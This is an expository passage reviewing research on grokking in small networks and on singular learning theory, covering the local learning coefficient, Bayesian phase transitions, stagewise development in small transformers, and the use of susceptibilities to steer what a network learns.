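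Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, offer an explanation in which the amount of data matters. After a network has fitted its training examples, most of each update scales up all the scores by the same factor, which lowers the loss without changing any answers. To turn scores into probabilities, the computer adds up their exponentials. When the right answer's score exceeds every other score by more than about 16, the other exponentials are so small by comparison that standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds them away. The computed loss becomes exactly zero, the gradient for the right answer vanishes, and useful learning stops. Small datasets are easier to fit, so networks trained on them reach this point sooner, sometimes before making any progress on unseen pairs.

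Prieto and colleagues tested this by changing the numerical precision. With 64-bit numbers, the breakdown came later and test accuracy rose further, while 16-bit numbers had the opposite effect. They also replaced the exponential with a function that grows only linearly. With this change, networks trained on 40% of the table grokked without weight decay, and their weights grew substantially as they did so. In another experiment, they removed the part of each update that only rescales the scores, and the networks generalised without the long delay.

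Grokking therefore requires neither weight decay nor shrinking weights. In Nanda and colleagues' networks, weight decay may have helped partly by keeping the scores small enough for the arithmetic to work. Varma and colleagues' theory still best explains what happens when weight decay is present, and the numerical explanation doesn't predict ungrokking. But their theory can't explain grokking in general, because the runs with modified arithmetic had no penalty on large weights to favour the more efficient circuit.

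A toy model in Gning and Dohmatob's *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) supports the same conclusion. The model could use one perfectly reliable feature or hundreds of irrelevant ones. It quickly fit the training examples using the irrelevant features and learned the reliable one slowly because its signal was weak. Grokking occurred without weight decay, and too much weight decay prevented it. The model has no circuit to discover, so it shows only that a difference in learning speed can be enough to cause the delay.

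### Which frequencies win, and how long it takes

Efficiency doesn't explain why a network ends up with waves in its weights, or why it ends up with some frequencies and not others. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) follows single neurons in two-layer networks. At the start, a neuron's random weights contain a little of every frequency. Each frequency grows at a rate that depends on its current strength and on how well the waves in the neuron's input and output weights line up. Because growth accelerates with strength, a small early lead becomes a large one, much as in sparse parity, and one frequency comes to dominate the neuron. With small starting weights, the initial strengths and alignments are enough to predict which one.

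When He and colleagues trained on 75% of the table with weight decay, the network first memorised the training data. At this stage it already answered unseen pairs correctly if their mirror image was in the training data, such as 5 + 4 when it had seen 4 + 5. Test loss then fell sharply while weight decay removed the losing frequencies. The total size of the weights was still growing while this happened, whereas in Nanda and colleagues' network it was shrinking. This is a second reason not to treat shrinking weights as the signature of grokking. In the last stage, weight decay dominated and accuracy slowly approached 100%.

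Other theories try to explain the length of the delay. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, starts from the fact that some changes to the weights alter predictions on unseen examples but not on the training examples. Once the network has fitted the training data, the loss exerts no force in those directions, and only weight decay acts on them. In a linear model, the number of steps needed to shrink the unwanted part of the weights from size s₀ to size s is approximately

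$$k \approx \frac{1-\beta}{\eta\lambda}\,\ln\frac{s_0}{s}$$

Here η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of weight decay before multiplication by η. The momentum β is the share of each update carried over into the next. With no momentum and ηλ = 0.0001, a tenfold reduction takes about 23,000 steps, and doubling the weight decay halves that time. In Kim's experiments on modular addition, the delay followed this scaling closely.

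Pracher and colleagues derive the same dependence on ηλ from a different mechanism. In their theory, weight decay keeps the network from fitting the training examples perfectly, and the small remaining error slowly strengthens the features the task requires. They tested the theory on 7,560 small MLPs with different learning rates and weight decays, and on 1,890 transformers. The time to generalise scaled as predicted in both. Very strong weight decay stopped the networks from generalising or even from fitting the training data.

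These results make grokking partly predictable. After timing one run, a researcher can estimate how the delay will change with the learning rate or the weight decay. Predicting the first run's delay would also require knowing s₀ and how small s must become. Kim's theory does not cover the jump in accuracy or grokking without weight decay. The scaling also does not reveal the mechanism, since linear models that learn no new features can show the same timing, as Pracher and colleagues note.

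### Steering the solution

In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) tested whether different training rules lead a network to different solutions for addition modulo 31. Every rule that led to grokking produced the same Fourier method, but the circuits differed greatly in size. With a standard optimiser, the circuit used the equivalent of 154 of the 256 neurons in the first layer. When the researchers rescaled the gradients so that every neuron received an equally strong learning signal, it used the equivalent of 254, and test accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6%.

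Circuit size had practical effects. Networks with spread-out circuits held up better when neurons were deleted, while those with concentrated circuits learned subtraction faster, in 640 epochs rather than 1,540, largely because they had nearly unused neurons available. The size of a trained network's circuit partly reflects the optimiser, so researchers should account for the optimiser when comparing circuits across models.

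Networks trained with some rules never grokked within 15,000 epochs. They fitted the training pairs, but their test accuracy stayed near zero. Sager and colleagues measured how much weight remained in directions that don't affect training outputs, as in Kim's theory. This weight stayed large under the rules that led only to memorisation and shrank under those that led to grokking. The result supports the weight-decay explanation for networks trained with weight decay, although among runs using the same rule, the measure did not predict which would generalise.

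### Does this happen in large models?

The original definition of grokking barely applies to language model pretraining because, as *Grokking in LLM Pretraining* (2025) explains, most models see each text about once, the texts come from many mixed sources, and the tests cover tasks that differ from the training data. There is usually no fixed set of examples that the model memorises and then keeps revisiting.

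Researchers therefore need a substitute for the split between training and test examples. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) bases one on what has already appeared in a model's training text. The study followed five grammatical phenomena in models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters. Accuracy consistently became high on the substitute training items before it did on the substitute test items. This is evidence of delayed generalisation in ordinary language training, but only in small models. The delay could also arise because familiar items are easier, without one circuit replacing another as in modular addition.

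The method of analysis, like grokking itself, is hard to transfer to other settings. Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to explain one small network that does one task with one circuit. Neel Nanda has since said that people overrate the circuit and what it reveals about grokking. In his view, the main achievement was showing that researchers can recover an unexpected algorithm from a trained network, and a tiny model with a clean mathematical task made that unusually easy.

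Restricted and excluded loss apply only to small networks trained on modular addition, whereas larger models solve much harder tasks with bigger and more numerous circuits. Nanda and colleagues expect that following a large model's training will require automated analysis and progress measures that don't depend on the task.

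## Singular learning theory and developmental interpretability

The local learning coefficient (LLC), which researchers can estimate without knowing the circuit, is one candidate for a progress measure that doesn't depend on the task. It comes from singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models with redundant weights.

### What the learning coefficient measures

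Different weights can give a neural network the same predictions. In many networks, for example, doubling the weights into a neuron and halving the weights out of it leaves every prediction unchanged. Classical statistics assumes that different weights give different predictions and that the loss curves upward in every direction around the best weights, but Watanabe's singular learning theory requires neither assumption.

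Its central quantity, the learning coefficient λ, describes how fast the region of nearly-as-good weights shrinks as we tolerate less extra loss. Suppose a network has a single weight w and its loss is w². The weights with a loss of at most ε lie between −√ε and √ε, so the region has length 2ε^(1/2). If the loss is w⁴, the length is 2ε^(1/4). The exponent is the learning coefficient, which is therefore 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴. When the tolerance falls by a factor of 16, the region for w² shrinks to a quarter of its length and the region for w⁴ only to half. With many weights, the volume of the region is approximately

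$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{m-1}$$

where c is a constant and the whole number m adds a slowly varying correction. The LLC is the value of λ in the neighbourhood of one solution.

If the weights affect the loss separately, their contributions to λ add up. A bowl in d dimensions has λ = d/2, and a weight with no effect on the loss contributes nothing. The loss w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴ has λ = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1. The rule doesn't hold for weights that interact. For example, w₁²w₂⁴ has λ = 1/4. A low LLC means that the solution is simple in the sense that it leaves the weights a lot of freedom. It does not mean that the bowl is wide, since 100w² has the same λ as w². Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) stress this in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, the main test of the theory on language models.

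### Free energy and Bayesian phase transitions

A Bayesian learner doesn't settle on one set of weights. It spreads probability over all of them, starting from a prior distribution and multiplying each setting's probability by e^(−nL), where L is that setting's average loss on n examples. The result, after rescaling, is the posterior. The free energy F of a region of weight space is minus the logarithm of the region's total before rescaling, so the region with the lowest free energy has the most posterior probability. Watanabe proved that for large n, under certain technical conditions,

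$$F \approx nL + \lambda\log n$$

where L is now the loss of the best weights in the region. A region can therefore win by fitting the data well or by being simple, and the fit matters more as the data accumulate.

Suppose solution B's loss is 0.01 lower than solution A's, but its λ is 5 higher. With 1,000 examples, B gains 10 from its better fit and loses 34.5 from its complexity, so the posterior strongly favours A. The gain and the penalty balance near n = 4,170, and above that the posterior favours B. Between about 3,670 and 4,670 examples, the odds shift from roughly 80 to 1 in favour of A to more than 80 to 1 in favour of B.

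Researchers call this switch a Bayesian phase transition. It resembles competition between two phases in physics, except that the number of examples both causes the switch and makes it sharper. The exact number at which the switch happens depends on smaller terms that the formula leaves out. If those terms add a constant 5 to B's free energy, the switch moves to about 4,730 examples.

### Estimating the LLC at a checkpoint

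Nobody can compute these volumes directly for a network with millions of weights. Researchers instead start from a checkpoint w* and take many small gradient steps with random noise added, while a weak force pulls the weights back towards w*. They then compare the average loss along the way with the loss at the checkpoint:

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\left(\overline{L(w)} - L(w^*)\right)$$

The number β sets how strongly the loss constrains the sampler relative to the noise. If the weights have a lot of freedom, the noise can move them far without raising the loss much, so the estimate is low. In the one-weight examples, with perfect sampling and no pull, the loss rises on average by 1/(2nβ) for w² and by 1/(4nβ) for w⁴, so the formula gives 1/2 and 1/4, as before.

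### The argument behind developmental interpretability

Xu's study of attention circuits applied interpretability tools to a series of checkpoints, which many people would now call developmental interpretability. The researchers who coined the term meant something narrower. They model training as Bayesian learning, use singular learning theory to predict transitions and design measurements, and then take these back to ordinary training to look for stages that nobody knew about. The case for doing this depends on five premises:

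1. The posterior favours the regions with the lowest free energy, as the formula calculates it, at realistic amounts of data.
2. Gradient descent resembles Bayesian learning closely enough.
3. The estimate of the LLC is reliable.
4. Changes in the LLC mark changes in the network's structure.
5. Those changes include the ones that matter for safety.

The formula is a theorem about the limit of infinite data for a network of fixed size. Dmitry Vaintrob's *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* objects that real networks have so many weights that, in the worst case, the formula might need exponentially many examples to become accurate. The formula also depends on exact redundancy, which a tiny imperfection destroys. For example, the loss w⁴ + 0.001w² has λ = 1/2, because the second term dominates very close to zero. But until the tolerance falls to about a millionth, the region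 of weights with loss below it shrinks almost as it does for w⁴. A measurement at a realistic scale would therefore give about 1/4, which describes the network better than the theoretical limit does. Vaintrob values such measurements for this reason but denies that they confirm the theory, and he argues that a different theory correctly predicts the free energy for one version of modular addition.

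*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence that the formula can work with modest amounts of data, at least in a very small network. The network compresses six inputs into two numbers and then reconstructs them. Its weights form six arrows in a plane, and many of its solutions are regular polygons. A pentagon, which leaves one input out, has a loss of 0.069 and a λ of 7. A hexagon has a loss of 0.048 and a λ of 8.5, because it fixes three more numbers and each adds 1/2. The formula predicted that the posterior would switch from pentagon to hexagon near n = 600, and sampling showed the switch between 600 and 700. Daniel Murfet, a co-author, regards the formula's validity for large models as an open empirical question.

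### Is gradient descent Bayesian enough?

In the same network, gradient descent paused at the solutions that dominate the posterior, and each sudden drop in loss came with a rise in the estimated LLC. But Chen and colleagues never saw the switch from pentagon to hexagon in training. They state that transitions in training and transitions in the posterior need not be related, since a barrier of high loss can keep gradient descent from reaching a region of high posterior probability. They hypothesize that every transition in training has a Bayesian counterpart, though not the reverse, but they could not establish a counterpart for two of the transitions they observed.

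A deeper mismatch is that a Bayesian transition, like the jump in Lavie and colleagues' theory of attention, happens as the number of examples grows, not within one training run. The posterior also describes a population of possible networks, whereas a run follows only one, and physicists don't speak of a phase transition in the path of a single particle.

Joar Skalse, who wrote the best-known critique, *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), accepts this premise on the grounds that gradient descent behaves much like Bayesian sampling in experiments. Murfet sees a bigger gap between the two. In the comments on Skalse's essay, another participant argued that only this gap explains why networks able to learn modular addition sometimes memorise it instead. Skalse replied that the posterior also gives memorisation some probability. Comparing how often trained networks memorise with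 the posterior probability of memorisation would test the two views.

Skalse mainly disputes the claim that singular learning theory explains why neural networks generalise. The learning coefficient λ depends on how a model represents a function, so a complicated function can have a lower λ than a simple one. Skalse describes a polynomial-fitting model that, Skalse says, prefers x⁴ to x² when both fit the data. Murfet was unsure about the details of the example but agreed that such models exist, and conceded that the theory does not yet explain why neural networks in particular generalise well. Murfet considers the theory useful for understanding phase transitions and emerging structure, and Skalse agreed that it might help there. The critique therefore does not refute the developmental programme, but it does show that a low LLC is not proof that a network will generalise.

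### How reliable are the estimates?

If the sampler's steps are too large, the estimate diverges, and if they are too small, it doesn't settle. If the pull towards the checkpoint is too weak, the sampler moves to nearby weights with lower loss. The theory defines the LLC only at a local minimum of the loss, and a network in mid-training is usually not at one. Hoogland and colleagues still got stable estimates by using a strong pull, but why this works is an open problem.

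Estimates can also be too low. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) tested the method on linear networks with a known learning coefficient. The estimates followed the predicted curve as the networks grew more complex, but were about 13% too low. In the polygon network, some estimates for very redundant solutions were negative, which is impossible for a true λ, though their order was correct. The shape of an LLC curve is therefore more reliable than any single value on it.

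### Stages in two small transformers

Hoogland and colleagues trained two transformers to test whether changes in the LLC mark changes in structure. One was a language model with two layers of attention heads, no MLPs and about 3 million weights. The other had about 50,000 weights. It received pairs of inputs and outputs from a random linear rule and had to predict the output for a new input.

They estimated the LLC at many checkpoints, smoothed the curve and placed a stage boundary wherever it levelled off. They measured its slope against the logarithm of training time, because the LLC changes more slowly as training goes on. The boundaries depend on the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing and how flat the curve must be to count as level. Once the researchers have set these, a program can find the boundaries without further human judgement.

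| Model | Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0 to 900 | Learned which token tends to follow the current one |
| Language | 900 to 6,500 | Learned common longer sequences and began to use token positions |
| Language | 6,500 to 8,500 | Previous-token heads began to form |
| Language | 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads formed and in-context learning improved |
| Language | after 17,000 | No significant change found |
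| Regression | 0 to 1,000 | Learned to predict the average, ignoring the examples |
| Regression | 1,000 to 40,000 | Learned to infer the rule from the examples |
| Regression | 40,000 to 320,000 (two stages) | Got worse on unusually large inputs and came to rely on fewer internal dimensions |
| Regression | after 320,000 | No significant change found |

The first four stages of the language model and all five stages of the regression model appeared in all five runs with different random seeds. In the regression model, standard measures of curvature did not detect three of the four boundaries between stages. In the language model, the attention heads that would later form the induction circuit began to read from and write to shared directions in the second stage, before their attention patterns or the model's predictions showed any sign of the circuit.

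This is good evidence that the LLC responds to something real, but it shows only a coincidence in time. A stage that lasts thousands of steps is likely to contain some change, and the researchers looked for changes after drawing the boundaries. They leave establishing a causal link to future work. The preprint's title says that degeneracy, the freedom that a low LLC indicates, "drives" development. The version published in 2025 replaces "drives" with "and", which fits the evidence better.

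The theory also doesn't explain why the LLC sometimes falls. In the usual Bayesian transition, the loss falls and the LLC rises, but the LLC fell in the language model's third stage and in the regression model's third and fourth. The theory allows this, because a falling LLC at constant loss would also lower the free energy. In the regression model, many weights in the normalisation layers, which rescale the network's internal vectors, shrank to zero. That may account for part of the fall, since the output then no longer depends on many other weights.

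### From whole networks to single heads

Hoogland and colleagues expect the LLC of a whole network to reveal only large-scale changes, such as the arrival of in-context learning. This is a problem for the premise about safety, because a dangerous tendency might involve few weights or matter only for rare inputs.

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, ICLR 2025) offers a partial answer. A refined LLC varies the weights of only one part of the network, such as an attention head, or calculates the loss on only one kind of text. In the same two-layer language model, the curves for individual heads separated as the heads took on different functions. Refined LLCs also led the researchers to a previously undescribed "multigram circuit", in which heads cooperate to predict memorised combinations of tokens.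 Daniel Filan's 2024 interview *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory* covers the discovery. Finding a new circuit is more impressive than detecting a known one, because the researchers could not have tuned their measurements to it. But someone must still choose which component and data to measure, which is hard if nobody suspects a problem yet.

Abrupt changes are worth watching for because they can make tests on earlier checkpoints misleading, but harmful tendencies could also develop gradually. None of these experiments involved a harmful behaviour, so the idea that such tendencies emerge abruptly remains untested.

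### The LLC during grokking

Grokking is a harder test because the training loss barely changes while the network changes how it solves the task. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on addition modulo 53 with 100 random seeds. The LLC, which they estimated from the training examples alone, rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on unseen pairs increased sharply, while training accuracy hardly moved. After the networks generalised, the LLC kept falling until it levelled off, but the curvature of the loss began to rise again.

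The LLC thus gave information about generalisation that the training loss did not, without using unseen examples or knowledge of the circuit. Cullen and colleagues explain this as a move from a complex memorising solution to a simpler general one, but their formulas support that explanation less well than the measurements do. For a network with K hidden neurons and numbers modulo p, they give a λ of at most pK/2 for the memorising solution and K(3p−1)/2 for the final one, which is about three times as large. The two aren't directly comparable, because the memorising formula treats the hidden weights as fixed and counts only the output weights. Together, the formulas predict a fall in λ only if the final network effectively uses less than about a third of its neurons.

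Cullen and colleagues also distinguish the number of examples from training time. In their account, the LLC shows which solution the posterior prefers, while the dynamics of training determine when the network reaches it. Lakkapragada tried to predict the timing from the drop in free energy. Of 500 networks trained on the same task, 168 grokked, and in those the delay was only weakly related to the drop, though in the expected direction. In the polygon network, even the direction of the relationship depended on how the analysis identified transitions.

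### Working back from structure to data

If data shape structure in a measurable way, it should be possible to reverse the calculation. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, start from a wanted change in a network's structure and calculate which training data would produce it. They first measure susceptibilities, which describe how much each structural measurement changes when one kind of example gets slightly more weight. If the matrix χ contains all the susceptibilities, then a small change dh in the data changes the structure by dμ, and the calculation can run the other way:

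$$d\mu = \chi\,dh \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad dh = \chi^{\dagger}\,d\mu$$

Here χ† is the pseudo-inverse of χ, which gives the smallest change in the data that comes closest to the target.

Wang and Murfet first applied this method to the induction circuit in the 3-million-parameter language model. The susceptibilities linked the circuit to repeated sequences in the text. When the researchers gave the tokens in these sequences no weight in training, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. When they doubled or quadrupled the weight, the heads formed earlier and matched more strongly. Aoyama and colleagues had already shown that induction heads depend on repetition, so this outcome is unsurprising. The method's contribution is that it let the researchers identify the relevant text by calculation.

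Their other experiment is a stronger test. They trained transformers to recognise correctly nested brackets, but left out all incorrectly nested sequences with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A network could therefore fit the training data perfectly by checking the nesting or just by counting brackets. To find out which rule each network had learned, they tested it on the omitted sequences, which a network that only counts would wrongly accept. With the original data, most networks counted, and average accuracy on this test was 31%.

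The researchers then added sequences that were almost correctly nested, chosen to raise the LLC of the nesting solution so that training would favor it less. Both rules reject these sequences, so the labels did not favor either rule. All 100 retrained networks learned to count, and average accuracy fell to 0.4%. This is the best evidence so far that the LLC can help control what a network learns, rather than only track it.

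The attempt to favour nesting was less successful. Wang and Murfet added sequences meant to raise the LLC of the counting solution, but the LLC fell for both solutions. It fell more for nesting, which still favoured that solution, and average accuracy rose to about 50%. They suggest that the changes to the data were too large for the calculation, which is exact only for tiny changes. The method also required networks that had already learned each rule, because the researchers had to measure susceptibilities in both. So far, it can steer later runs only towards structures that researchers have already seen.

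Much of this work comes from Timaeus, which began in October 2023. In June 2026, its researchers joined former members of the UK AI Security Institute in a new organisation, Sequent, which soon changed its name to Resolution. Resolution has announced a grant of up to $160 million from the funder Coefficient Giving. Its founders say that singular learning theory might show when to intervene in training, but not what behaviour to aim for.
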